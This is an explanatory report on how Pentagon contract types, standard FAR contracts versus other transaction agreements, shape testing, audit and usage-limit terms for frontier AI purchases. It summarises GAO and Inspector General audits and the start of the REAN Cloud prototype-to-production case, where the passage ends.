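# How Defense Contract Types Shape Oversight of Frontier AI

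## How the Pentagon buys AI and where contract terms come from

The United States military gets its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable AI models of 2024, according to a Stanford count cited in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Department of Defense (DoD), also named the Department of War under a September 2025 executive order, therefore pays for access to models that developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google built largely for civilian customers.

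A written agreement governs each purchase, and the price is only one of its terms. The agreement may require the developer to test the model before anyone relies on it, give government auditors access to the developer's records, or forbid the military to use the model for certain purposes, but it may also do none of these.

The terms of an agreement depend partly on its type, and DoD has two broad types to choose from. A standard contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal purchasing, and its defense supplement, the DFARS. Those rules prescribe many clauses word for word. An other transaction agreement (OT, or OTA in some sources) follows neither rulebook, so the government and the company negotiate from a "blank sheet of paper," a phrase from GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025).

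### Standard contracts

A contracting officer, the official with power to bind the government, drafts a standard contract by choosing its type and then inserting the clauses that the FAR and DFARS prescribe for a purchase of that type, size and subject. The officer can add requirements specific to the program, usually in the statement of work, but needs formal permission to leave out a prescribed clause.

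An AI purchase can take several forms within this family. Officials who know fairly precisely what they want can sign a firm-fixed-price contract. Otherwise, they can agree to reimburse the company's costs, within limits. They can also order from an existing contract, such as the Federal Supply Schedule, a catalog of preapproved vendors and prices that the General Services Administration runs for the whole government. GAO adds that officials can use streamlined procedures if the AI qualifies as a commercial product or service, which roughly means something the vendor also sells to the general public.

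The commercial route involves fewer prescribed clauses, and Congress has been reducing their number further. Section 1821 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 (the annual law that sets defense policy) revised the treatment of clauses for commercial items. Section 1824, according to LexBlog, bars DoD from making prime contractors pass unlisted clauses down to their commercial subcontractors. A model developer that reaches the military through another company's software can easily be such a subcontractor. Section 803 of the House version of the next year's act would also limit how certain FAR and DFARS clauses apply to commercial products, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026).

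The FAR is also shrinking. In April 2025 the president ordered an overhaul that would keep only provisions that are required by statute or otherwise needed for simplicity, an effective procurement system, or the protection of economic and national security interests. The council in charge has issued new text part by part, and agencies apply it through their own guidance before formal rulemaking. So a standard contract still comes with terms already in it, but a 2026 contract for a commercial AI product may have rather few.

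The FAR governs how agencies license a contractor's intellectual property. The government normally needs the owner's permission to use that property, and a license grants that permission and sets its scope. Where public money paid for development, the government may obtain broader rights in the resulting data. It has a much weaker claim to a commercial model developed at private expense, so its rights depend mostly on the license. For commercial software, procurement rules have long required agencies to accept the license the vendor customarily offers the public, to the extent that it fits federal law and the agency's needs. A standard contract can therefore include the developer's usage policy, its contractual list of prohibited uses.

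### Orders, ceilings and obligations

The dollar figure in a contract announcement is often a maximum. This is clearest with an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity (IDIQ) contract, which agencies use when they don't know in advance how much they will need or when. The contract sets the terms, and the government then buys through individual orders. The government promises to buy only a minimum amount, which can be very small. The contract's ceiling is the most that all the orders together may cost, while its obligations are the money the government has legally committed so far.

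Suppose DoD awards an AI company an IDIQ contract with a guaranteed minimum of $1 million and a ceiling of $100 million. In the spring an Army office orders $6 million of model access, and in the autumn a Navy office orders $9 million. Obligations now total $15 million rather than $16 million, because the orders count toward the minimum. DoD can order up to $85 million more but doesn't have to. To go above the ceiling, it would have to raise it through a modification, which is a numbered amendment to the contract.

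The clauses of the IDIQ contract govern every order under it. If the contract lacks a testing requirement that an office wants, the office can add one to its own order, provided the addition stays within the contract's scope. The added requirement does not carry over to other offices' orders.

OTs can also have ceilings that exceed the amount obligated. The difference matters for the legal thresholds below because the approval rules for OTs depend on an agreement's expected cost with every option included, not on what DoD has committed so far.

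### Other transaction agreements

The other transaction dates from 1958, when the law that created NASA let the agency enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". In 1989 Congress gave a temporary version of this authority to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Congress later made the authority permanent, extended it to the whole Defense Department, and widened it from research to prototypes and production. *Department of Defense Use of Other Transaction Authority*, a February 2019 study by the Congressional Research Service, which does research for members of Congress, recounts this history.

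The law defines an other transaction (OT) mostly as an agreement that is not a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement, but an OT still binds both sides. The Department of Defense's proposed rule *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) lists the usual elements of a contract, including offer, acceptance and consideration, and adds approval by an agreements officer, who can negotiate and sign OTs for the government.

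According to the Congressional Research Service, the procurement laws that do not apply include the Competition in Contracting Act, the Cost Accounting Standards, the Contract Disputes Act, the Truth in Negotiations Act (under which contractors certify their cost or pricing data) and the Bayh-Dole Act, which gives the government certain rights in inventions it helped to fund. Several of these laws exist to protect taxpayers. Without them, officials may include, change or omit terms on audits, payment, termination, intellectual property and disputes.

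Laws that apply regardless of the type of agreement still cover other transactions (OTs). These include the Trade Secrets Act, as well as parts of the Freedom of Information Act and the Anti-Deficiency Act, which forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided. The Tucker Act, which lets companies sue the government over contracts, also applies, and a separate provision extends procurement ethics rules to prototype OTs. Losing bidders have less recourse than under a standard contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears protests against contract awards, will not review the award of an OT, only a timely complaint that an agency used its OT authority improperly.

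DoD's authority to use other transactions (OTs) comes from two sections of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which older studies cite as 2371 and 2371b. Section 4021 covers basic, applied and advanced research. As far as practicable, a research OT under this section should not duplicate work DoD already has under way, and government funding should not exceed what the other parties contribute.

Section 4021 also exempts a company's proposal, and the business plans and technical information it submits in confidence, from mandatory release under the Freedom of Information Act for five years after DoD receives them. This protection plausibly covers proposals for prototype OTs too, because the statute places prototype projects under the authority of section 4021. The list of protected material does not include the signed agreement, although other exemptions may allow DoD to withhold parts of it.

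### The tests in section 4022

AI deals mostly depend on section 4022 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. An official must satisfy several conditions to use it.

The work must be a prototype project and directly relate to the effectiveness of DoD personnel or to improving systems that the department uses or plans to acquire. The statutory definition of "prototype", which Congress added in December 2022, is broad. It includes a proof of concept or a model, reverse engineering of obsolete parts, agile development, any creation, design or demonstration of operational utility, and "a pilot or novel application of commercial technologies for defense purposes". A chatbot that millions of people already use can therefore be a prototype if the military is trying it on a new task. Because the definition introduces this list with "includes",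 other kinds of work may also qualify.

Officials must then use competitive procedures "to the maximum extent practicable", a looser standard than the one for ordinary contracts. A company that won its prototype OT competitively and completed it can later receive a production award without a new competition.

The project must also meet one of four conditions:

- At least one nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution takes part to a significant extent.
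- All the significant participants outside the federal government are small businesses or nontraditional defense contractors.
- Sources outside the federal government pay at least one third of the total cost.
- The agency's senior procurement executive finds in writing that exceptional circumstances justify an arrangement that an ordinary contract could not practicably provide, or a chance to widen the supply base that it could not offer.

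The first condition is usually the easy one for a large AI developer. A company of any size is "nontraditional" if for the past year it has not performed a DoD contract or subcontract subject to full coverage under the Cost Accounting Standards. GAO's list of the ten vendors with the highest OT obligations from fiscal years 2021 through 2024 includes Microsoft as a nontraditional contractor, with $1.7 billion.

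Expensive projects need a senior signature. The thresholds count all options, and none of the officials named for prototype OTs may delegate the decision.

| Expected cost | Who decides in writing | Required finding on the use of an OT | Notice to the congressional defense committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype OT, up to $100 million | No special approval under section 4022 | None | None |
| Prototype OT, above $100 million and up to $500 million | Head of the contracting activity, or the director of DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit or the Missile Defense Agency | Essential to the success of the project | None |
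| Prototype OT, above $500 million | Senior procurement executive, or one of the same three directors | Essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days before |
| Follow-on production, above $100 million | A service acquisition executive, one of the three directors, or one of two under secretaries | Essential to critical national security objectives | At the time of the award |

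In the last three rows, the official must also find that the project met the statute's conditions. The head of a contracting activity runs a buying organization, such as an Army contracting command. The Defense Innovation Unit brings commercial technology into the military.

A prototype OT of $200 million falls in the second row. A fairly senior official has to sign a finding, but section 4022 does not require anyone to tell Congress beforehand. The findings concern whether an OT is the right type of agreement. None of them requires the official to consider whether the product is safe, or the agreement's terms on testing, audits or use.

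These figures are current, though some official documents still show older approval levels. DoD's proposed rule of September 2024 assigns the $100 million decision to the senior procurement executive and the $500 million decision to an under secretary. Three months later, the defense act for fiscal year 2025 moved each decision down a level without changing the dollar amounts. The act for fiscal year 2026 made no substantive change to the section. PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*, a copy of the law updated in September 2026, lists only one amendment from that act, which corrected "Undersecretary" to "Under Secretary".

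### GAO's access to records

Section 4022 leaves audit terms open, with one exception. A prototype OT that provides for total payments above $5 million must include a clause that lets the Comptroller General, the head of GAO, examine the records of any party to the agreement and of anyone who takes part in performing it. DoD's proposed rule would specify how the clause passes down to participants, also with a threshold of $5 million in government payments.

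The exceptions are broad and favor the kind of company OTs are meant to attract. A company is exempt from the requirement if, in the year before the agreement, it signed no other agreement giving a government entity audit access. A developer new to federal work is therefore exempt, whatever the value of the deal.

A narrower rule covers a company whose only government agreements in that year were OTs or cooperative agreements. GAO may examine only the types of records that those earlier agreements let the government examine. If a developer negotiated an audit clause that covers few records in its first OT, that clause can limit what GAO sees under the second. A company that also holds a standard contract with audit access does not get this protection.

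The head of the contracting activity can also waive the clause after determining that applying it would not be in the public interest. The waiver takes effect only if DoD notifies Congress and the Comptroller General, with reasons, before signing the agreement. In every case, GAO's right under the clause ends three years after the final payment.

Even when it applies in full, the clause covers only records. GAO could use it to read a developer's invoices or, with some persistence, its test reports, but the clause does not entitle GAO to test the model.

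### Three kinds of oversight term

Three kinds of contract terms matter for oversight of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day): safety and testing requirements, audit and access rights, and limits on use. These terms come from different people, and the type of agreement affects how much say each person has.

Safety and testing requirements are duties to evaluate the model, meet a stated standard, report failures or let the government run its own trials. In a standard contract, the program office usually writes these requirements with the contracting officer. The officials who maintain the FAR and DFARS can also prescribe a clause for every contract of a given type, and Congress can direct them to do so. A company that dislikes a prescribed clause has little choice but to decline the contract or hope for a deviation. In an OT, the program office and the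 agreements officer can ask for the same duties, but no prescribed clause applies automatically if they forget to include testing, and the company can negotiate all of the wording.

Audit and access rights let outsiders inspect a company's books, documents or systems. Standard contracts include many of these rights through prescribed clauses, particularly when the government reimburses costs, and fewer when it buys a commercial product at a fixed price. In an OT, the statute requires only the clause giving GAO access, subject to the exceptions above. DoD has a separate policy on its own access to OT records. Beyond that, the government can inspect logs of a model's behavior or see the results of the developer's internal evaluations only if an agreements officer negotiated the right to do so.

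Limits on use define what the military may not do with the model. The vendor normally writes the first draft of these limits. Under a standard contract, the vendor's usage policy can become part of the contract through the commercial license, and the contracting officer can refuse terms that conflict with federal law or the agency's needs. Under an OT, the parties negotiate the limits along with the other terms. The government can counter with an "any lawful use" clause, which lets it use the model for every purpose the law allows.

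The three kinds of terms also bind different parties. Testing duties and audit rights are obligations the government places on the vendor, while a usage policy is a restriction the vendor places on the government. Public argument often groups both as "safeguards", but a contract can include either without the other. An agreement with an "any lawful use" clause may still require extensive testing by the developer, and one with a strict usage policy may give auditors no access to anything. The remedies differ as well. If a developer skips a required test, the government can withhold payment or terminate the contract. If an official breaks a usage policy, the company has to notice and object, and on a classified network it may have no way of noticing. Whatever the contract contains, officials are still bound by the limits that statutes and DoD's own policies put on military operations.

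Congress can add terms of all three kinds, but the method differs for each family of agreements. A new duty for standard contracts often doesn't take effect until the FAR or DFARS is changed, which can take two to four years or longer, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. OTs are outside both rulebooks, so that change would not apply to them. To impose a duty on OTs, Congress has to amend the OT statute, as it did for GAO's access clause, or write a law that applies regardless of the type of agreement.

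### The case for OTs, and the directives of 2025

Supporters of OTs point first to the companies that avoid working with DoD. Firms that seldom work for the government have told GAO that DoD is an unattractive customer because of its demands on intellectual property, the time it takes to award a contract, and the requirement to set up a government-unique cost accounting system. Cost accounting rules dictate how a contractor assigns its expenses to particular contracts, so that the government can check what it is paying for. A company that sells software subscriptions at a list price has no other reason to keep such records.

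DoD also has less influence over these firms than it once did. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal share of U.S. research and development spending fell from 65 percent in 1960 to 24 percent in 2016, while the business share rose from 33 to 67 percent. Corporate investment in AI passed $250 billion in 2024. A supplier with ample private funding can turn down a defense contract if it finds the terms too burdensome.

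The other argument for OTs is speed, but the evidence for it is more mixed. The Congressional Research Service quotes a senior Air Force official who praised OTs for avoiding protests that could last "a couple of years". But GAO must decide a protest within 100 days and resolves 70 percent of cases in under 60, according to the same study. Negotiating every term from scratch also takes time, at least for officials new to it.

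The accounting argument for OTs is somewhat weaker since Congress loosened the rules for standard contracts in the defense act for fiscal year 2026. The act raises the threshold for applying the Cost Accounting Standards to $35 million and the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, according to HKA's *Government Contracts*. It also raises the threshold for certified cost or pricing data from $2.5 million to $10 million. For nontraditional contractors in particular, JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA* explains, the main question on a standard contract is now whether the price is reasonable rather than whether each cost is allowable. An AI developer that once needed an OT to avoid government accounting rules may now be able to avoid them under the FAR.

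Doubling the threshold for full coverage weakens one reason for using OTs, but it should also make them more widely available. A company counts as nontraditional if it has no contract under full coverage, so a higher threshold should let more companies qualify and make the first condition of section 4022 easier to meet.

In the conference report on the defense act for fiscal year 1999, Congress reserved OTs for "exceptional cases" in which a normal contract or grant would not give DoD sufficient access to affordable technology. In the act for fiscal year 2018, it directed the Secretary of Defense to establish a preference for OTs in science, technology and prototyping programs where he judged that appropriate.

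The executive branch went further on March 6, 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025), a one-page memorandum. It makes the software acquisition pathway, a set of procedures for delivering software quickly in increments, the preferred route for software development in business and weapon system programs, and it makes OTs and commercial solutions openings the default within that pathway. A commercial solutions opening is a broad, competitive call for commercial proposals, and the resulting award can itself be an OT, with negotiable terms on matters such as data rights, as Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) notes.

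The memorandum covers only programs still in the planning phase, and only where a project meets the statutory requirements, so the four conditions and the approval thresholds still apply. An office that only subscribes to a commercial model may not be running a software pathway program. GAO observed in September 2025 that, outside that pathway, contracting officers could still choose whichever approach they thought most appropriate.

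Its last instruction on the subject, which may matter most for oversight, bars DoD's components from issuing further guidance "on this point" that sets out restrictive measures, frameworks or policies beyond what statute requires. Read broadly, this would stop the Army or the Navy from requiring a particular testing clause in every OT for AI, though a narrower reading is that it protects only the default itself. On either reading, an agreements officer can still negotiate a testing clause in a single deal, which leaves the matter to that officer's judgment and bargaining position.

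The White House's *Executive Order 14265* (2025) followed on April 9 and directed a preference for OTs across defense acquisition, not just for software. Albon's *In the wake of Hegseth's software memo, experts eye further change* reported "a mix of optimism and angst" among military officials and industry executives in the first two weeks after the March memo, and noted that the tools the memo singled out had existed for years. DoD's use of OTs was growing before either directive. By GAO's count, the department's annual obligations through them rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal year 2024.

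## What auditors found in other transaction agreements

GAO and the DoD Inspector General, which is part of the department, have both audited DoD's growing use of OTs. Their audits from 2019 to 2025 mostly concern whether DoD knew who was getting the money and whether officials had followed the OT statute. Both offices picked small samples by judgment rather than at random, so a count such as "nine of 11" applies only to the agreements the auditors read.

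### The first surge, 2016 to 2018

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2019) used the Federal Procurement Data System, the government's database of contract awards, to measure prototype OTs from fiscal years 2016 through 2018. Annual obligations rose from $1.4 billion to $3.7 billion, and new awards from 34 to 173. (GAO now gives a higher figure for fiscal year 2016, $1.8 billion, largely because it adjusts for inflation.) Even so, prototype OTs never accounted for much more than 1 percent of DoD's annual obligations through contracts and OTs.

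DoD reported that a nontraditional company or nonprofit research institution played a significant part in 88 percent of the new awards and funding changes. But 71 percent of the money went to two traditional contractors, Lockheed Martin and Aerojet Rocketdyne, and three firms that manage consortia. A consortium is a group of companies, universities and nonprofits organized around a field of technology. DoD signs one OT with the consortium's manager, which passes the money to the members that carry out each project.

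Much of that money may well have reached nontraditional members, but the database recorded only the manager. In fiscal year 2018, for example, the Army signed an OT with a $10 billion ceiling for a consortium working on defenses against weapons of mass destruction. By March 2019 it had obligated $116 million. The database didn't show how many projects that money paid for or which members were doing them. The agreements officer's own records showed 44 projects, all involving nontraditional companies.

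GAO also read the files of 11 prototype OTs from fiscal year 2018, drawn from the four DoD components that had obligated the most through such agreements that year. In nine cases, the agreements officer had followed the office's rules for review before award. In the tenth, a DARPA officer signed a $7.8 million OT without the required review by a superior. In the eleventh, an Army director who normally reviewed awards of that size signed a $10 million OT himself and had a subordinate review it. Officials later reviewed both agreements and found no problems with them. GAO made no recommendations because senior contracting officials said they would address the lapses.

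The 11 awards took between 45 and 370 days from solicitation to signature. GAO had earlier found a median of about nine months for 129 standard contracts related to weapon systems, so some OTs were much faster than the typical standard contract and at least one was slower.

### Awards through consortia

The DoD Inspector General's April 2021 audit covered 13 consortium awards worth nearly $25 billion. Personnel had not properly tracked the OTs and did not have an accurate count of them or their value, according to Washington Technology's *Spending through OTAs lack of guidance, data, IG finds* (2021). They also had no consistent basis for negotiating consortium managers' fees and did not secure restricted information sent to consortium members. Defense Pricing and Contracting, the office in charge of DoD contracting policy, agreed to write rules for awarding and tracking consortium projects.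 From 2015 to 2019, 57 percent of DoD's OT obligations went through consortia, according to the same audit, as reported in Nextgov's *Audit Finds Inconsistencies in How DOD Buys through Consortia* (2021).

GAO published its own audit of consortium awards in September 2022. It found that DoD had obligated more than $24 billion for prototypes through consortia in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, nearly two thirds of all its prototype OT spending. Part of this paid for COVID-19 vaccines. DoD could not say how much each of its 28 consortia had received, so GAO calculated the amounts from federal data and records from DoD and the consortium managers. The medical consortium received the most, $8.0 billion, followed by armaments with $5.0 billion and aviation and missiles with $2.6 billion.

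For the other half of the audit, GAO chose 12 OTs with high spending unrelated to COVID-19, read their documents and interviewed the officials responsible. The officials had little guidance on how to structure a consortium agreement, when to create a new consortium, or what to pay a consortium manager. Managers in GAO's sample kept between 0.7 and 21.3 percent of a project's value.

DoD agreed with all six of GAO's recommendations, but GAO lists none as closed. It counts three as partially addressed, including the main one, on tracking each consortium's money. In a July 2022 memo, DoD told contracting offices to report the manager and the members working on a project, but not which consortium they belonged to. The other three recommendations concern guidance for officers. DoD promised a memo on those subjects for fall 2024 but had not issued it by July 2025.

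### Eligibility checks that no rule required

The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Other Transactions and the Use of Nontraditional Contractors* (2022) covered OTs awarded directly to companies. DoD had reported 889 of these to Congress for fiscal years 2019 and 2020, worth $23.6 billion. The auditors selected 12 from each military department, divided equally among awards to nontraditional companies, awards to traditional contractors with a nontraditional partner, and awards in which the contractor shared the cost. Two of the 36 were made under a different statute, which left 34, worth $5.0 billion. The auditors read each file and questioned the officials involved.

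Their headline conclusion was favorable: officers had awarded the OTs in accordance with the statute. The files were much less reassuring. DoD had "no requirement to validate that the contractor met those conditions," as a spokesperson for the auditors put it in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tightening rules for non-traditional contracts in wake of internal audit* (2022), and practice varied accordingly:

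- **Nontraditional status.** Some officers accepted a company's own statement that it was nontraditional. On a Marine Corps award of about $440,000, personnel inferred the status from the company's registration as a small business in photographic equipment, although the award was for navigation and detection instruments. They did not know that the company had several parent companies, whose own defense work could have affected its status.
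- **Significant participation.** Officers judged before signing whether the nontraditional partner would do significant work, but had no guidance on checking afterwards that it had. For a $5.6 million Army award, the officer acknowledged that no official report covered the partner's work.
- **Cost sharing.** The file for a $9 million Air Force award had no procedure for tracking the contractor's share of the cost, and the officer could not explain how anyone had verified it.

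These findings mean that DoD could not have shown that some companies were eligible for their awards, but they don't prove that any ineligible company received one. The auditors questioned only one sum of money, $800,000 in costs that a Navy contractor incurred before its agreement took effect. The Navy resolved the question by finding the letter that approved those costs.

The auditors also found that companies with large defense sales could legally qualify as nontraditional contractors. Microsoft received a $15 million prototype OT for war-gaming under this status, although DoD had obligated $645 million to the company in fiscal year 2019 and $702 million in fiscal year 2020. Verizon's business arm also qualified, with $406 million in DoD obligations in the 12 months before its award. Better checking would not fix this problem, because both companies met the legal definition, which depends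 on cost accounting coverage and not on how much a company sells to the military. The auditors suggested that DoD discuss with Congress whether the definition still reflected the purpose of OTs.

Defense Pricing and Contracting accepted the five recommendations addressed to it and promised to cover them in the next edition of DoD's Other Transactions Guide, which came out in July 2023. The DoD Inspector General still lists one of them as open. That recommendation is for guidance on checking, throughout a project, that the nontraditional company does the work it promised.

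### One agreement with gaps in its file

The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2023) concerns a single OT, number W912CG-21-9-0001. The Army awarded it in March 2021 to KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, to speed up high-risk COVID-19 patients' access to antibody treatments. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) paid for the work. After a congressional inquiry about the two departments' roles, the auditors interviewed Army contracting officials and read the agreement file and the correspondence with HHS.

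On February 16, 2021, the Army asked three companies for short proposals, due the next day. Two replied. Army officials said that HHS had identified the three through market research, but the Army's file contained no record of that research and no explanation for approaching those companies. The auditors therefore could not determine whether the award met the statute's requirement to use competition for OTs as far as practicable. They did not ask HHS for its records, so the research may have taken place.

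The Army let KPMG start work under a $150 million limit before it had a full cost proposal, then settled on $142.7 million in June. HHS asked to end the program that November, citing a shortage of the treatments, the arrival of other drugs, and a high cost for a small share of the national effort. When the Army terminated the agreement in 2022, its total cost was $44.7 million. Army officials said KPMG had met its schedule, delivery and cost targets. The auditors could not check this against the monitoring records because HHS held them and the DoD employee who had supervised the work no longer had access.

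The advisory contained no new recommendations. It pointed to two from the 2021 consortium audit, one on competition and one on keeping records of major decisions. DoD had agreed to both but had not finished making the promised changes by September 2023. The Inspector General expected those changes to apply to all OTs.

### Obligations since 2021 and the production gap

GAO's September 2025 audit covers more money than any other in the series. It drew on federal award data for fiscal years 2021 through 2024, DoD's report to Congress, contract documents, interviews, and a closer study of 18 weapon systems. Adjusted for inflation, obligations have risen tenfold since fiscal year 2016, and most of that rise had happened by 2021. Obligations have since fallen and recovered.

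| Fiscal year | Prototype OTs through consortia | Other prototype OTs | Production OTs through consortia | Other production OTs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $8.1 billion | $7.5 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.2 billion | $16.8 billion |
| 2022 | $6.0 billion | $4.7 billion | $0.02 billion | $1.1 billion | $11.8 billion |
| 2023 | $7.1 billion | $6.9 billion | $0.19 billion | $2.0 billion | $16.2 billion |
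| 2024 | $7.0 billion | $9.1 billion | $0.45 billion | $1.6 billion | $18.2 billion |

The 2021 total includes $3.4 billion that the Army obligated for a COVID-19 vaccine, which accounts for much of the drop the following year. Over the four years, prototype OTs made up $56.3 billion of the $62.9 billion, or 90 percent.

Some older data problems had eased. Officials had correctly named the consortium members doing the work in 84 percent of the relevant records for fiscal years 2023 and 2024. But DoD still could not determine how much money reached nontraditional companies. It had marked OTs worth about $59 billion as having significant participation by at least one such company. That total includes the full value of each agreement, even if the company was only a subcontractor. Congress has since ordered DoD to set up a process by December 2025 for tracking the number and value of awards to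 these companies.

The largest gap was in tracking what happens after a prototype succeeds. The follow-on production award can be either a production OT or a standard contract. DoD tracks production OTs in the federal database but has no reliable way to identify a standard contract that grew out of a prototype OT, so agreements officers report these contracts by hand once a year. For fiscal year 2023, they listed 48. GAO checked them and found that only seven were standard production contracts, while most of the rest were OTs. DoD officials said they had accidentally left a field out of the data request, and they restored it for the following year.

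Congress had received poor information on this subject before. The DoD Inspector General's *Management Advisory* (2022) reported that at least 20 of the 889 "prototype" OTs for fiscal years 2019 and 2020 were follow-on production agreements, worth a total of $1.5 billion. Another 62 were purchases for experiments under a separate law. DoD only partially agreed with the recommendation to develop tracking policies, because the database had offered a separate label for production OTs since June 2019. The auditors replied that officers were not using the label or did not know about it.

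The Defense Innovation Unit tracked what followed the 450 prototype OTs it awarded from fiscal years 2016 through 2023, and 62 projects, about 14 percent, went on to a production OT or a standard contract. DoD has no such rate for the department as a whole. The rate would help in judging whether OTs work. It also matters for oversight, because a move to a standard contract brings in the clauses that the FAR and DFARS prescribe, and DoD does not know how often that happens.

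GAO recommended that DoD build a systematic process to track standard production contracts that follow from prototype OTs, and report fully and accurately which consortium members perform each project. DoD agreed with both recommendations, which GAO lists as open.

### Why ten weapon programs planned to switch

The GAO audit covered 18 weapon systems in Army air and missile defense, Army long-range fires, and military space. All had used prototype OTs. Ten had moved, or planned to move, to standard contracts for further development and production. Two planned to use OT authority for follow-on production without a new competition, and two satellite programs planned to field equipment under successive prototype OTs. The remaining four, including a howitzer the Army had canceled, had no settled path.

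Officials gave several reasons for preferring standard contracts for production. Under the FAR, the government can end a contract on its own initiative and the contractor generally cannot, whereas some OTs let either side withdraw. FAR clauses can also require a contractor to support its proposed costs with data, and make it easier to bring in DoD's auditors. One official who had signed a production OT believed the government would have gotten a better deal under a standard contract, because the contractor would have had to disclose more about its costs.

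Habit and statute also limited the use of production OTs. Some Army officials had wanted to use them, but their leadership said the programs were too expensive. Other programs did not qualify for follow-on production or could not use it, because their technology still needed development when the prototype phase ended.

The switch caused little trouble. Officials on one program said the additional FAR requirements added as much as three months, and nontraditional subcontractors on two Army programs struggled with cost accounting rules.

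The "ten of 18" figure is a poor forecast for AI because the programs were mostly large, government-specific weapons, and the prime contractors were mostly traditional companies that already had FAR-compliant accounting. Officials told GAO that existing commercial products were better candidates for production OTs, and that smaller projects such as software applications could more easily meet the conditions for follow-on production. One of the two programs that planned to use follow-on production authority was a software-intensive command system for missile-warning satellites. A frontier model is more like that program than like a missile, so an AI developer that starts with a prototype OT may well stay under an OT.

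### Safety terms and the defenders' reply

The audits are good evidence that DoD's data on OTs were weak for years and that officials can have less insight into costs under OTs than under a standard contract. The cost finding applies only partly to AI, because the cost accounting rules exempt commercial contracts, so a standard contract for a commercial model would often lack those protections too.

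The audits contain no findings on the safety of a model or the limits on its use, because no audit in the series set out to examine them. The closest case is a $10 million Army OT for an AI-based war-gaming tool, which was part of GAO's 2019 sample. GAO described how the officer confirmed that the company was nontraditional. The company had no record in the government's vendor register, and market research found no disqualifying work as a subcontractor. The audit did not cover how the Army would test the software or what it might use it for. GAO and the Inspector General examined testing in separate audits of AI buying.

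Defenders of OTs answer the criticism of weak controls by arguing that a flexible agreement can contain any control the officer asks for. An officer can write the FAR's termination rights or cost data requirements into an OT, and can also require model testing, for which the FAR has no ready clause. Defenders therefore blame particular agreements for weak controls, and argue that more rules would destroy what makes OTs useful. Acquisition Talk's *DoDIG finds issues in OT reporting, consortium mgmt fees, and more* (2021) predicted that the consortium audit would lead to extra bureaucracy and OTs that look like regular contracts. It also criticized the auditors for never trying to assess whether OTs were good for innovation. That criticism is fair, but without reliable production data, defenders would also have trouble showing that OTs get good results.

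The reply is right about the law, and the audits describe some officers who did more than was required. The officer responsible for the $10 billion consortium wrote an acquisition plan that no policy required, because she thought an agreement with such a high ceiling needed one. A Marine Corps officer looked into a supposedly nontraditional partner, found that it was not really separate from a traditional contractor, and made the contractor share the cost instead. But other officers in the same audits skipped checks that no rule required. Army auditors, whose work the DoD Inspector General summarized, reported in 2020 that OTs did not always have safeguards to ensure that contractors met security requirements or that officials verified invoices before paying them.

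How well this flexibility protects the government therefore depends on the officer using it, and experienced officers are scarce. Officials from one DoD component told GAO that they had turned down requests for production OTs because they lacked qualified staff. Others warned that the shortage could worsen if demand for OTs grew while DoD cut its acquisition workforce. The directives of March and April 2025 were meant to increase that demand.

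## From prototype to production: an Army cloud award and a combat headset

A company that wins a prototype OT in competition can receive a far larger production award without competing again. Officials on the two weapon programs that planned to use this shortcut told GAO they cared more about saving time than about whether the production award was an OT or a standard contract. One of the shortcut's legal conditions is the only provision in section 4022 that makes an award depend on how the product performed.

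### The conditions for skipping a second competition

Section 4022(f) allows a follow-on production award if the prototype OT provided for one, DoD used competitive procedures to choose the participants, and the participants "successfully completed the prototype project provided for in the transaction". For awards above $100 million, a senior official must also make written findings and notify Congress. A cost-sharing requirement for the prototype does not carry over to production.

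The statute defines follow-on production, which PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4022* summarizes as contracts to produce or sustain what a successful prototype demonstrated. It doesn't define "successfully completed", so the criteria for success depend on the prototype agreement. If the agreement is vague, the official who signs the production award decides whether the prototype succeeded.

Congress set stricter conditions in a separate law for the military services, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §4424*. Under that law, a service can choose a prototype for production and rapid fielding without the usual competition only if someone has also shown that it works in a relevant setting. The project must also meet a high-priority combat need or reduce weapon costs. Section 4022 does not require such a demonstration.

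The completion rule is looser for a consortium, which under the Department of Defense's (DoD) 2024 proposed rule can receive a production award once its members finish one prototype or subproject, even if its other work is unfinished. Congress has also widened a similar shortcut for standard contracts. According to LexBlog, Section 1823 of the fiscal year 2026 defense act broadens DoD's authority to award follow-on production contracts to a single source when the original award was made competitively.

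### A $950 million award for moving software

The best-known test of these conditions began in January 2017, when an accident at a building damaged some of U.S. Transportation Command's servers. In response, its commander set up a team on the risk of local outages. The team wanted an automated way to move old software into a commercial cloud and turned to the Defense Innovation Unit. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018), the decision on the later protest, recounts what followed.

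The unit posted a call for proposals on its website for 12 days in March 2017 and received 21 short proposals. Oracle, a large database and cloud company, did not send one. Officials compared each proposal with the call but not with the other proposals, picked five companies to give demonstrations, and asked two for full proposals. In May the Army, which handled the contracting, signed a $2.4 million prototype OT with REAN Cloud to move up to six applications into Amazon's cloud.

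In August a modification added a second job, moving "enclaves" (networks of interdependent applications), and raised the agreement's value to $9.0 million. By November the command had concluded that REAN had fulfilled the requirements, although the enclave work was still going on.

The Army signed the production OT on February 1, 2018, with a ceiling of $950 million. That was more than 100 times the value of the enlarged prototype and about eight times the command's estimate of $117 million for the production work. Officials set the ceiling that high because other DoD offices were interested in placing orders, and the agreement let them do so, much as an IDIQ contract would. The Army's public notice mistakenly gave the value as $950,000.

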